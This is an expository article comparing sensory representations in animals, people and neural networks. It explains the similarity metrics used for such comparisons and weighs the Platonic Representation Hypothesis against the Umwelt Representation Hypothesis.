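# Differences in sensory representation across species, individuals and artificial networks, and the case against a universal account

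## What a sensory representation is and how two are compared

A sensory system converts light, sound, chemicals or some other stimulus into activity in an animal's nervous system. An artificial neural network, a program built from many simple units whose connections change as it trains on data, converts images, sentences or recordings into activity in those units. Researchers can record the activity each stimulus produces in either system and ask whether another species, individual or network arranges the same stimuli in the same way. Neuroscientists have long made such comparisons between brain areas, people and species, and machine learning researchers have adapted the methods to networks.

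Much of the recent interest comes from universality, the claim that all sufficiently capable systems come to share the same representations. The strong form of the claim covers all of a system's representations, while the weak form covers only a core subset. Most of the evidence for and against universality consists of similarity scores, which are easy to misread without knowing how researchers compute them.

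### Activity as a point in a space

A representation is the pattern of activity across many internal units by which a system encodes a stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe this pattern as a point in a space where each neuron's activity is one coordinate. An apple and a pear give different points, and the points for many stimuli form an arrangement. Researchers usually compare two systems' representations by comparing these arrangements. Later stages of processing can easily treat two stimuli differently if their points are far apart, but cannot distinguish them if their points are the same.

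The same definition works for artificial networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns each input a list of numbers, and that list is again a point in a space.

Two systems can't be compared by matching unit 1 in one with unit 1 in the other, because the numbering is arbitrary and two brains rarely have the same number of neurons. The problem remains even when two networks have the same design, since hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes. If someone shuffles the units in one layer of a network and reroutes their connections to match, every output stays the same, but a unit-by-unit comparison with the original would find little in common. A subtler problem arises when units mix features. One network might have a unit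 for redness and a unit for brightness, while another has one for their sum and one for their difference. Both carry the same information, and the distances between stimuli agree up to a change of scale, but no unit in one network matches a unit in the other.

Researchers can try to find a map from one set of units to the other, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that this is difficult and generally requires separate experimental data. Most scores therefore either fit such a map as part of the calculation or do not need one.

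### Four scores

All four scores below compare two systems' responses to the same $n$ stimuli. Table $X$ holds one system's responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and table $Y$ holds the other's. The tables can have different numbers of columns. For linear prediction and CKA, researchers first subtract each column's average from that column.

**Linear prediction** looks for the weighted sum of units in $Y$ that comes closest to each unit in $X$. The score is the share of variation in $X$ that these weighted sums account for:

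$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

Here $B$ is the table of weights, and the double bars with a square mean the sum of all squared entries. The score can change when $X$ and $Y$ swap places, because a rich representation may perfectly predict a poor one but not the other way around. With many units and few stimuli, the weights can fit almost anything, so neuroscientists test them on stimuli left out of the fitting. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, researchers fitted weights from a network's units to single electrodes in the visual cortex of macaques and then predicted responses to new images. For V4, a visual area partway along the processing stream, the best network layer reached a correlation of 0.95 after correction for noise.

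**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) needs no map between units. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of stimuli within one system, do the same within the other, and then correlate the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho(d_X, d_Y)$$

The lists $d_X$ and $d_Y$ each hold $n(n-1)/2$ distances, and $\rho$ is usually a rank correlation. It equals 1 when the pairs have the same order, from most to least alike, in both systems, and it is near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Because RSA compares the distances and not the original units, it can relate a human brain to a macaque brain, or either of them to a network or to people's judgments of similarity. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because a scanner may distort the distances while preserving little more than their order.

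**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) also compares relations between stimuli, but it uses products of activity patterns where RSA uses distances. In its linear form:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X \rVert \; \lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert}$$

The top line adds up the squared products between every unit in one system and every unit in the other, and the bottom line scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed the score for networks. It argued that rotating a representation or rescaling it as a whole should not change a good measure of similarity, but stretching some directions more than others should. The paper tested the score on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different random starting weights. For every layer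 of one copy, the most similar layer of another copy should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear prediction.

The directions in each representation can be ranked by how much its activity varies along them. CKA weights a match between a direction in $X$ and a direction in $Y$ in proportion to the variance along both, so two systems can differ completely along a low-variance direction and barely change the score. Kornblith and colleagues found that what their networks shared lay mainly in the highest-variance directions. In the second-to-last layer, which has 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes in the training set. A direction of variation that other systems do not share is called an idiosyncratic dimension.

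**The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score** drops most of the arrangement and keeps only the question of which stimuli lie closest together. For each stimulus $i$, researchers list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each system, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and count how many names appear on both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that every stimulus has the same $k$ neighbours in both systems. Huh and colleagues used this score to compare vision networks, which were given images, with language networks, which were given the captions. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), that test used 1,024 image-caption pairs and $k = 10$, for which chance agreement is about 0.01. Chance agreement can be higher for the other scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić,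 2026) shows that CKA can rise with the width of a network even when two representations are unrelated.

### Four objects and two animals

Two representations can get a high similarity score despite a large difference between them. In a small hypothetical example, one animal sees colour along a red-green axis and a blue-yellow axis. In its representation, ripe fruit lies at (3,0), unripe fruit at (0,0), a leaf at (0,1) and the sky at (0,5). Another animal lacks the red-green axis and keeps only the second coordinate, so for it the four objects lie at 0, 0, 1 and 5. The four objects give six pairwise distances in each animal. In the two-axis animal, for instance, the distance from ripe fruit to leaf is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.16$.

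| Pair | Distance, two-axis animal | Rank | Distance, one-axis animal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit, unripe fruit | 3.00 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ripe fruit, leaf | 3.16 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ripe fruit, sky | 5.83 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Unripe fruit, leaf | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Unripe fruit, sky | 5.00 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Leaf, sky | 4.00 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Tied distances share the average of their ranks. The one-axis animal cannot tell ripe from unripe fruit by colour, but the correlation between the two columns of ranks is still about 0.88, which most readers would take for close agreement.

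The correlation comes from the sky, which is far from every other stimulus in both animals' representations, so the three pairs that include it rank high in both columns. Without the sky, three pairs remain, and their rank correlation is 0. An RSA score therefore depends on the stimuli as well as the two systems, and someone who picks the stimuli without considering what the animals need to tell apart can get almost any score.

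The choice of correlation also affects the result somewhat. Nili and colleagues advise against Spearman's, the usual rank correlation, when one system produces many ties, as the one-axis animal does. In their simulations, Spearman's correlation was higher for two crude models, which predicted equal distances for many pairs, than for the model that had generated the data. They prefer Kendall's tau-a, which gives 0.73 here.

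The other scores differ from one another on the same four objects. Linear CKA is 0.94. The two-axis animal's activity predicts the one-axis animal's perfectly, while prediction in the other direction accounts for 77 per cent of the variation. The nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ is lower, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on how one breaks a tie, because the closest thing to unripe fruit is a leaf for one animal and ripe fruit for the other. All of these scores summarise the arrangement correctly, but a fruit-eater depends on one distance in the table, and a score can be high even when that distance is zero.

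### The noise ceiling

The example assumes perfect measurement. In a real experiment, a brain responds somewhat differently each time the same picture appears, and the scanner adds errors, so even a perfect model of a brain area would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could reach given how variable the measurements are.

Nobody has the perfect model, so Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on the score it would get. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's table of distances with the average table of the whole group. That average includes the person's own noise, which inflates the correlation. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's. A network that scores 0.40 when the ceiling is 0.42 has captured nearly everything the data can show, and a better test would need better recordings.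 The same score leaves a great deal unexplained if the ceiling is 0.80. Because the ceiling is based on agreement between people, any real difference between them is treated as noise, so a model can reach the ceiling and still fail to describe any one person.

### Systematic differences and adaptive differences

If two systems differ by more than noise can explain, several claims about the difference are possible, and they need different evidence.

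The most modest claim about a difference between two representations is that it is repeatable, meaning that it is still there when both systems are measured again. A further claim is that some property of the systems predicts it, such as the pigments in an animal's eye or the images in a network's training set. A difference that meets both conditions is systematic. It is adaptive only if it also exists because it serves the system's own tasks, which being systematic does not establish. For example, two copies of a network that started from different random weights can differ in ways that recur at every measurement, but nobody would say that those differences serve a purpose.

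The one-axis animal's colour vision is systematic, since its missing pigment predicts exactly which distances shrink. It might also be adaptive, if the animal feeds at night and does better by using its receptors for sensitivity to dim light. But the animal may instead have inherited its eye from ancestors that never had a red-green axis, in which case twenty related species with the same eye count as one piece of evidence. The axis may have disappeared through drift, the random spread of gene variants, in a population where losing it did no harm. Or the loss may be a by-product of a change in how the eye develops, which selection favoured for an unrelated reason. All of these explanations are compatible with the animal getting along well.

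Three kinds of evidence can distinguish adaptation from other explanations. Researchers can use an optimality model to work out which representation would serve the animal best, given the task and the trade-offs, and then check the animal against it. This is convincing to the extent that they fixed the trade-offs beforehand, because adjusting them afterwards can make almost any eye look optimal. Repeated evolution is harder to explain away. If separate lineages take up the same way of life and each evolves the same arrangement, shared ancestry cannot account for the match, and drift would have to produce the same result repeatedly. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter the representation or the surroundings and measure whether the animal does worse at the task. Such experiments are comparatively easy with artificial networks, because researchers can retrain a network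 with a new objective and hold everything else fixed. They still have to show that the resulting difference improves performance on that objective, since it could be a side effect of the change in training.

Huh and colleagues hold that artificial networks, as they grow and train on more tasks, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that systems align only as far as they develop under the same constraints. "Umwelt" is a biologist's word for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. They argue that the remaining differences between species, individuals and networks are systematic and adaptive.

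## The case that capable systems converge on one representation

Huh and colleagues see convergence as part of a wider change in AI. Engineers once wrote separate programs for parsing sentences and judging their tone, but now a single large network does both, along with many other tasks. Over the same period, researchers found that networks with different designs, objectives and training data arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways. Huh and colleagues think this trend has an endpoint, which they call the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of a cave whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like those shadows. Both come from one world, so a network that models either of them well enough should recover the same statistical description of that world.

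It builds on an idea that Bansal and colleagues named the Anna Karenina scenario in 2021, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike, while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. In the scenario, networks that perform well represent the world alike, while those that perform badly can differ in any number of ways. Huh and colleagues add that the good networks share a model of reality. The scenario could hold without this addition, since good networks might be alike only because they learned from the same internet data or because engineers copy one another's designs.

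To test the scenario, Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision networks by how well they performed on a standard collection of visual tasks. Within each group, they used the mutual nearest-neighbour score to measure how similarly the networks arranged a set of photographs of places. The best-performing networks arranged the photographs much more alike than the weakest did, as the scenario predicts. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks, a result that Koepke and colleagues have since retested on much larger datasets. Language networks that matched a strong vision network more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. These are all correlations, and better networks also have other things in common, such as more of the same training data.

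Model stitching is an older test that needs no similarity score. Researchers cut two networks partway through and join the front of one to the back of the other with a simple learned map. If the hybrid still works, the back half can use what the front half produces. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. The hybrid performed well, although early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

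### Why training might push networks together

Training looks for the function $f$ that solves

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\,[\mathcal L(f,x)] + \mathcal R(f) \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that the network's architecture can express, $\mathcal L$ is the error on the training tasks, and $\mathcal R$ is a penalty on complicated solutions. According to Huh and colleagues, each of these pushes networks towards the same representation.

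The error term narrows the choice because every task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night could do it from overall brightness, the colour of the sky or the presence of lit windows. If it also has to find pedestrians and judge distances, fewer representations will do. Cao and Yamins had called this the contravariance principle, which holds that harder goals have fewer solutions. But the principle leads to a single representation only if the systems face much the same tasks, because the few representations that suit one demanding set of tasks might have little in common with those that suit another.

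A larger network can express more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Two small networks may settle on different approximations to the optimum, while two large ones would both reach it. This again assumes that there is one optimum, or at least that different training objectives have similar optima.

Larger networks also pose a problem for the argument, because they can fit the same data in many more ways, some of them needlessly elaborate. Huh and colleagues respond by pointing to the penalty term, which favours simple fits. Engineers often add such a penalty deliberately, but deep networks tend towards simple fits even without one, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows with size. If so, larger networks would converge on the same simple solutions instead of elaborate ones.

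### From events in the world to a shared geometry

None of this shows what the shared representation would contain. Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical answer for an idealised world, but only as one candidate.

The world in this model is a sequence of separate events, $z_1, \dots, z_T$, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. An observation turns each event into something a system can record, such as a picture or a word. Observation is deterministic and one-to-one, so each event always produces the same picture, and no other event produces that picture.

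Some events tend to happen close together in time. For two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$, the probability of finding them within a short window of each other is

$$P_{\text{co}}(x_a, x_b) \;\propto \sum_{|t-t'| \le T_{\text{window}}} \mathbb P(X_t = x_a,\; X_{t'} = x_b)$$

A contrastive learner is a network that trains by telling pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It assigns each observation a list of numbers, $f(x)$, and bases its guess about a pair on the inner product of the two lists, which one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The learner does best when the inner product equals the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine, up to a constant $c$:

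$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P_{\text{co}}(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Given enough data and training, a network can match it exactly if the world is smooth enough in a technical sense.

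The last step uses the one-to-one assumption that each event has exactly one picture and one word. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events they depict, and so do the two words for those events. The pointwise mutual information is therefore the same for pictures, words and events. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on words end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant, which drops out when one converts inner products into distances. Their representations therefore have the same geometry.

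A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that ripe fruit, unripe fruit and birds each make up a tenth of all events. By chance, ripe fruit and birds would account for 0.01 of nearby pairs. If they account for 0.03, their pointwise mutual information is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Birds avoid unripe fruit, so unripe fruit and birds account for only 0.005, which gives $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. A network trained on colour photographs and one trained on accurate captions would both learn these two values. Now suppose that the camera cannot distinguish red from green. Ripe and unripe fruit become one observation, which makes up a fifth of all events and forms 0.035 of nearby pairs with birds. Its pointwise mutual information with birds is $\log(0.035/0.02)$, or about 0.56, and further training on the same photographs cannot separate ripe fruit from unripe.

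Real observations are not one-to-one, but Huh and colleagues give some evidence that the conclusion can roughly hold anyway. They laid out colours by how often the colours occur together in a collection of small photographs, and compared this with a layout based on colour distances in networks trained only on text. Both resembled the layout of human colour perception.

### Limits that the hypothesis's authors accept

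Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly cover observations that lose information or add randomness. They doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and they do not see how a picture could convey a belief in the freedom of speech. They therefore suggest a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which the information shared by two systems' inputs and the capacity of each network limit how far the systems converge. To test this, they had a language model shorten long, detailed descriptions of images by different amounts. The more detail a description kept, the better its representation matched that of the image.

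The capped version is easier to defend but considerably weaker. If two animals have sensors that pick up different things, it predicts that their representations will agree about whatever both can detect, while the rest can differ. The remaining disagreement with Bosch and colleagues is mostly about how large the shared part is.

Huh and colleagues do not claim convergence in robotics, which has no standard way of representing the state of the world. They also note that a system that only predicts protein structures may share little with one that only keeps a car in its lane, and that for such narrow jobs a shortcut detached from reality may work better than a faithful model. Some of the convergence may also result from researchers' choices, they add, because researchers tend to build systems that resemble people and to favour designs that suit the available hardware. Ramidi and Scharp (2026),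 in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share a geometry but reject the Platonic conclusion, partly because all the data come from human life on Earth.

Agreement between vision and language networks rose as the networks became more capable, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remainder is noise or a set of major differences. Either way, the result is weak support for the strong form of universality, which requires agreement to keep rising nearly to 1. The weak form requires only a common core, which researchers can look for directly.

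### A small core shared with the brain

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) split the activity of many vision networks into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activity varies along them. They tested whether each component was also present in other networks. They extracted more than 200,000 components from the trained networks.

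To score a dimension for universality, they used linear prediction to estimate its value for each image from another network's units. They repeated this with every other network in the set and took the median correlation:

$$\text{Universality}(d) = \operatorname{median}(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, \dots, r_{d,m})$$

A dimension that every other network contains scores close to 1, and one that no other network contains scores close to 0. The score for brain similarity works the same way, except that the predictions come from people's brain activity. Eight people looked at the same 872 photographs in a scanner that tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of activity. Chen and Bonner averaged the correlations across the eight people.

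They did this for three sets of trained networks, which differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training task, and for one set of untrained networks. The table gives the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity in each set.

| What differed between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation with component rank controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
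| Starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, meaning that neither the other networks nor the brain shared them. A much smaller group scored high on both. Almost no dimensions were shared with the brain but found in only a few networks. We would expect more of these if resembling human vision depended on a particular architecture or task.

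Dimensions with high variance are easier to find in any system, so they could score well on both measures for that reason alone. When Chen and Bonner held component rank fixed, the correlations in the trained sets fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 (last column of the table). A relationship remains, but a good part of the original one came from variance.

Learning seems to matter even though the untrained networks have the highest correlation in the table. Their shared dimensions resembled the brain much less than those of the trained networks and mostly tracked coarse patterns of light and dark. In the trained networks, the 100 most universal dimensions from a late layer grouped images into people, animals, food and sports. Distances between images along these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with distances between the images' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

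Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and compared it with the brain by RSA. The scores hardly changed, and those of the trained networks rose slightly on average. Fewer than ten dimensions therefore account for most of the similarity that RSA finds between a network and the visual cortex. This is partly because dimensions with little variance barely affect the distances that RSA compares. A discarded dimension may still be important for how the network or the animal functions.

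The study supports the weak form of universality and counts against the strong form, at least for these networks. Chen and Bonner caution that universality in their sense is relative to the set of networks compared. If every network in a set were trained to count red pixels, red-pixel count would qualify as universal. The networks in their main sets also learned from the same pool of images. In a preliminary check, networks trained on different kinds of images, including faces and large scenes, still shared some dimensions, and those were again the most brain-like.

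### Sentences on which models disagree

Neuroscientists often rank networks by how well they predict brain activity, hoping to find the one that works most like the brain. But on ordinary stimuli, many networks do about equally well. Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, tried to separate them by choosing sentences for which the representations of a group of language models differed as much as possible, then scanning people as they read those sentences.

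The models all predicted responses in the brain's language areas poorly for sentences on which they disagreed, and better for sentences on which they agreed. If one model were the right description of those areas, it should have kept predicting well when the others failed. The researchers found the same pattern in vision, where networks predicted brain responses better for images that they represented alike than for images that they represented differently.

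The natural explanation is that models predict the brain through the features they share, and that features specific to one model contribute little. A model's high ranking may then be weaker evidence about its particular architecture or objective than researchers have assumed. This conclusion depends on brain responses being reliable enough to predict, and the sentences that the models represent differently could also be unusual ones that people's brains respond to less consistently. People's brains did represent these sentences in some way, which none of the models captured well. The result is consistent with brains and models sharing a core set of features while each also has features outside it.

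### Object dimensions across 162 networks

Chen and Bonner's principal components are mathematically convenient but often hard to interpret. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used a different method on a larger collection of 162 networks. They gave each network 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories and measured how similarly it represented each pair. They broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions on which no photograph can score below zero, a constraint that tends to produce recognisable themes such as "animal" or "food". To score a dimension, they matched it one to one with its closest counterpart in every other network and averaged the agreement after correcting for chance.

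The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between almost 0 and 0.54. Even two training runs of the same network don't agree perfectly. Their agreement, which had a median of 0.84, sets a ceiling on the scores, and the best dimensions reached 64 per cent of it. Human raters found no theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped objects by what they were.

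Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted macaque brain activity and human choices better. Across the 162 networks, average universality correlated at 0.74 with success in predicting the activity of inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in two macaques. It correlated at 0.76 with success in predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions was slightly but reliably better at predicting people's choices, getting 42 per cent right compared with 37 per cent for the less universal half and 33 per cent for guessing.

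Mahner and colleagues also found no detectable relation between universality and either the number of parameters or accuracy at classifying images, which fits poorly with the pressures that Huh and colleagues describe. This result and the earlier finding that able networks cluster together could both be true, because Huh and colleagues compared networks with others of similar ability, while Mahner and colleagues compared each network with all the rest. A strong network could resemble other strong ones without resembling the average network more. Still, if size alone drew networks towards a common optimum, one would expect universality to rise at least slightly with the number of parameters.

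Training tasks did make a difference in one comparison. Twenty-five networks with the same architecture and the same images, each trained on a single visual task, had low universality overall. Those trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest, and one trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. This agrees with Huh and colleagues' own warning that special-purpose systems might not converge.

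The two decompositions differ on how much the idiosyncratic part matters. In Chen and Bonner's analysis, the universal dimensions tended to have high variance and dominated the comparison with the brain. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much of a network's own table of similarities each one explained. Universal and model-specific dimensions contributed about equally, so the differences between networks make up a substantial part of their geometry. Mahner and colleagues describe convergence as "far from complete". They also note that their collection favours networks suited to tasks people find useful, which is close to the objection that all the systems in such tests are human-centred.

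### Agreement down to single units

The formal argument for a Platonic representation specifies the distances between stimuli but not the units that encode them. Applying the same rotation to every point in the space preserves all the inner products but changes what each unit responds to. Two networks could therefore converge on the same geometry without having any units in common.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compare two hypotheses. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, networks share a geometry, but the directions of their units are arbitrary. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, separately trained networks also develop similar units. To test this, they pair the units of two networks as well as possible, allowing for different numbers of units, and then gradually rotate one of the representations. If the directions are arbitrary, rotation should not make the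 match worse. They found that the responses of single units in the first layer of a deep network were not arbitrary.

Directions that recur in this way are called privileged axes. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for them in networks and in recordings from several brain systems. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report practical benefits, including fewer active neurons, less wiring and better generalisation. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that category-selective units also develop in networks, to which faces and food do not matter. This counts against the idea that neurons selective for faces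 or food exist because those things matter to people.

A possible reason lies in how a unit's output depends on its input. Many networks use units that stay silent until their input passes zero and then respond in proportion to it, so a graph of the response has a kink at zero. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that these kinks can force units to match. Suppose that a weighted sum of one network's units reproduces the other's at two successive layers. A weighted sum can stretch or rotate a representation but cannot remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks have to coincide, and each kink belongs to a particular unit. The guaranteed share of matching units in a layer is

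$$\text{matched share} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the first network's layer and $m$ is the smallest number of units with a working kink that the layer needs in order to solve the task. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 60, at least 60 per cent of them have a counterpart in the other network.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two such networks match up to a weighted sum at their final layer, they match in the same way at every earlier layer. Because real networks never match exactly, they prove approximate versions of their results too. They conclude that brains and networks will probably inevitably converge when the tasks are hard enough.

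The conclusion depends on both systems solving the same task with almost no spare units. Large modern networks usually have spare units, and the guarantee weakens in a layer where $d$ is much bigger than $m$. With 1,000 units and the same task, it covers 6 per cent. Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase as networks grow, whereas this proof is strongest for the smallest network that can solve the task. The proof also gives no reason to expect a match between two animals, or an animal and a network, whose tasks differ.

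## The case that each system's representation fits its own way of life

Animals have very different tasks, and each animal only needs to detect the parts of the world that matter for its own. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll began his work from this idea in the early twentieth century. Bosch and colleagues take the term Umwelt, an ordinary German word for environment, from him. His best-known example of the idea is a tick.

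### The world of a tick

Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, describes a female tick that has just mated. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. The smell makes her drop. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a hairless spot, bores into the skin and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and has to climb back up. After her meal, she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

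The tick responds only to a passing mammal's smell, the touch of its hair and the warmth of its bare skin. The smell makes the tick drop, the hair makes it run about, and the warmth makes it bore in. The mammal's colour, shape and voice have no effect. Uexküll counted both what an animal perceives and what it does as parts of its Umwelt. Everything else belongs to its surroundings, which he thought were the human Umwelt.

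Uexküll argued that the poverty of the tick's world is not a defect, because she needs it to act with certainty, which matters more to her than richness. But her cues can mislead her. When experimenters offered ticks other liquids behind artificial membranes, the ticks drank anything at the right temperature. If we treat the tick's perception as a representation, blood and warm water are the same point in it, although a chemist would put them far apart. This does her almost no harm in a forest, where warm things that smell of butyric acid are usually mammals, whose blood she can drink.

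An Umwelt can also be finer in some places than in others. Uexküll cited an experiment by the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, who held the two points of a compass a little over a centimetre apart against the back of a person's neck. The person felt two points, but as the compass moved down the back with the gap unchanged, they gradually seemed to merge into one. Touch is much finer on the fingertips and the tip of the tongue, and Uexküll connected this to how much each area of skin matters for touching things.

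Klinke (2023) notes in *Arguing With Jakob von Uexküll’s Umwelten* that the geographer Friedrich Ratzel had already used the word Umwelt in 1899, ten years before Uexküll, for the environmental forces that shape human societies. Uexküll gave it the meaning it has here. He rejected natural selection and believed that a plan governs living things. Anyone who explains an Umwelt as an evolved adaptation therefore keeps Uexküll’s description of animals but replaces his explanation of why they suit their surroundings.

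### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to brains and artificial networks. Under their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, systems align to the extent that they share ecological constraints, meaning whatever shapes a system's representations. For an animal, these include its surroundings, its sensors, the movements its body can make, its goals, and the energy and neurons available to it. For a network, they are mainly its data, architecture and objective.

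Most networks lack some of the constraints on brains. Bosch and colleagues mention how much energy and wiring a brain needs and how quickly an animal has to acquire an ability as it grows up. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, also applies the same weights at every position in an image, whereas a brain has no way to copy its connections from place to place.

The hypothesis predicts partial alignment because most systems share only some constraints. Two animals that navigate the same wood in daylight face the same obstacles, so their representations should have something in common, even if one is looking for nectar and the other for mice.

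The hypothesis can also account for features that every known system shares, as long as a shared constraint explains them. For example, Huh and colleagues point out that artificial and biological vision systems often contain detectors for edges at particular angles. On the Umwelt view, this could be because edges are common in almost any scene, and the systems need not be converging on the same complete model of reality.

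### The argument against a single optimum

Bosch and colleagues also argue directly against universality. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. If universality is true, all systems are approaching one best representation, and whatever they do not share is noise or unfinished convergence.
2. Species, individuals and networks differ in systematic ways.
3. These differences suit what each system has to do in its own surroundings.
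4. A difference that helps a system do what it has to do is neither noise nor unfinished convergence.
5. Therefore, no single representation is best for every system.

The evidence for premises 2 and 3 comes from animals with different senses, animals that organise similar signals differently, differences between people, and differences between people and networks.

Premise 1 describes a stronger view than many defenders of universality hold. Chen and Bonner suggested that some of the many idiosyncratic dimensions in their networks might be left over from the random starting weights, while others might be "unique representational strategies" that individual networks had learned, so they did not dismiss these dimensions as noise. Bonner has also studied differences between people. Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual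 experience*, decomposed brain scans of people watching films. Patterns peculiar to individuals persisted across several orders of magnitude of dimensions, so a handful of dimensions cannot account for them. Han and Bonner wanted to explain how different brains create unique experiences from the same input, which suggests that they did not regard the differences as noise.

Huh and colleagues come closer to premise 1, since they leave open whether the unexplained part of their scores is noise. But they expect systems with different sensors to differ. In one of their examples, touch could convey the shapes of objects but not their colours. A defender of the weak form of universality, which only requires a shared core, can therefore accept premises 2 to 4. The argument is a problem for the strong form.

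Structure alone is not enough to support premise 3. In the networks that Mahner and colleagues studied, about 71 per cent of the variance along the least universal dimensions came from differences between photographs of the same kind of object, such as two photographs of chairs. A network can ignore such differences if it only names objects, but it has to register them to judge lighting or viewpoint. These dimensions could therefore be useful for some tasks, although the variance doesn't show that any network benefits from them.

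### Animals and the limit of unlimited capacity

The strong form has another defence, because it is a claim about what happens as data, capacity and tasks increase without limit. No animal is near that limit, and ticks are among the furthest from it, so a tick's representation provides little evidence about what happens there.

If, as this defence holds, real brains are too far from the limit to count against universality, they are also too far from it to count in its favour. The resemblance between networks and human brains then needs another explanation. Huh and colleagues suggest shared constraints on tasks and data, an explanation Bosch and colleagues could easily accept. Evolution shaped human vision for tasks such as detecting objects and separating them from the background, and engineers train networks to do the same tasks.

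Bosch and colleagues reply that even if a global optimum existed, and limited capacity kept every system from reaching it, universality would still not explain why the differences between systems are useful. A bee with a much larger brain, for example, would still fly, live on nectar and see ultraviolet light that we cannot. Their hypothesis implies that it would use the extra neurons to get better at finding flowers and returning to its nest, and would not come to represent the meadow as humans do. This seems right if the bee's way of life stays the same. But Huh and colleagues claim convergence only for systems that take on more and more tasks, and taking on thousands of new tasks would change the bee's way of life.

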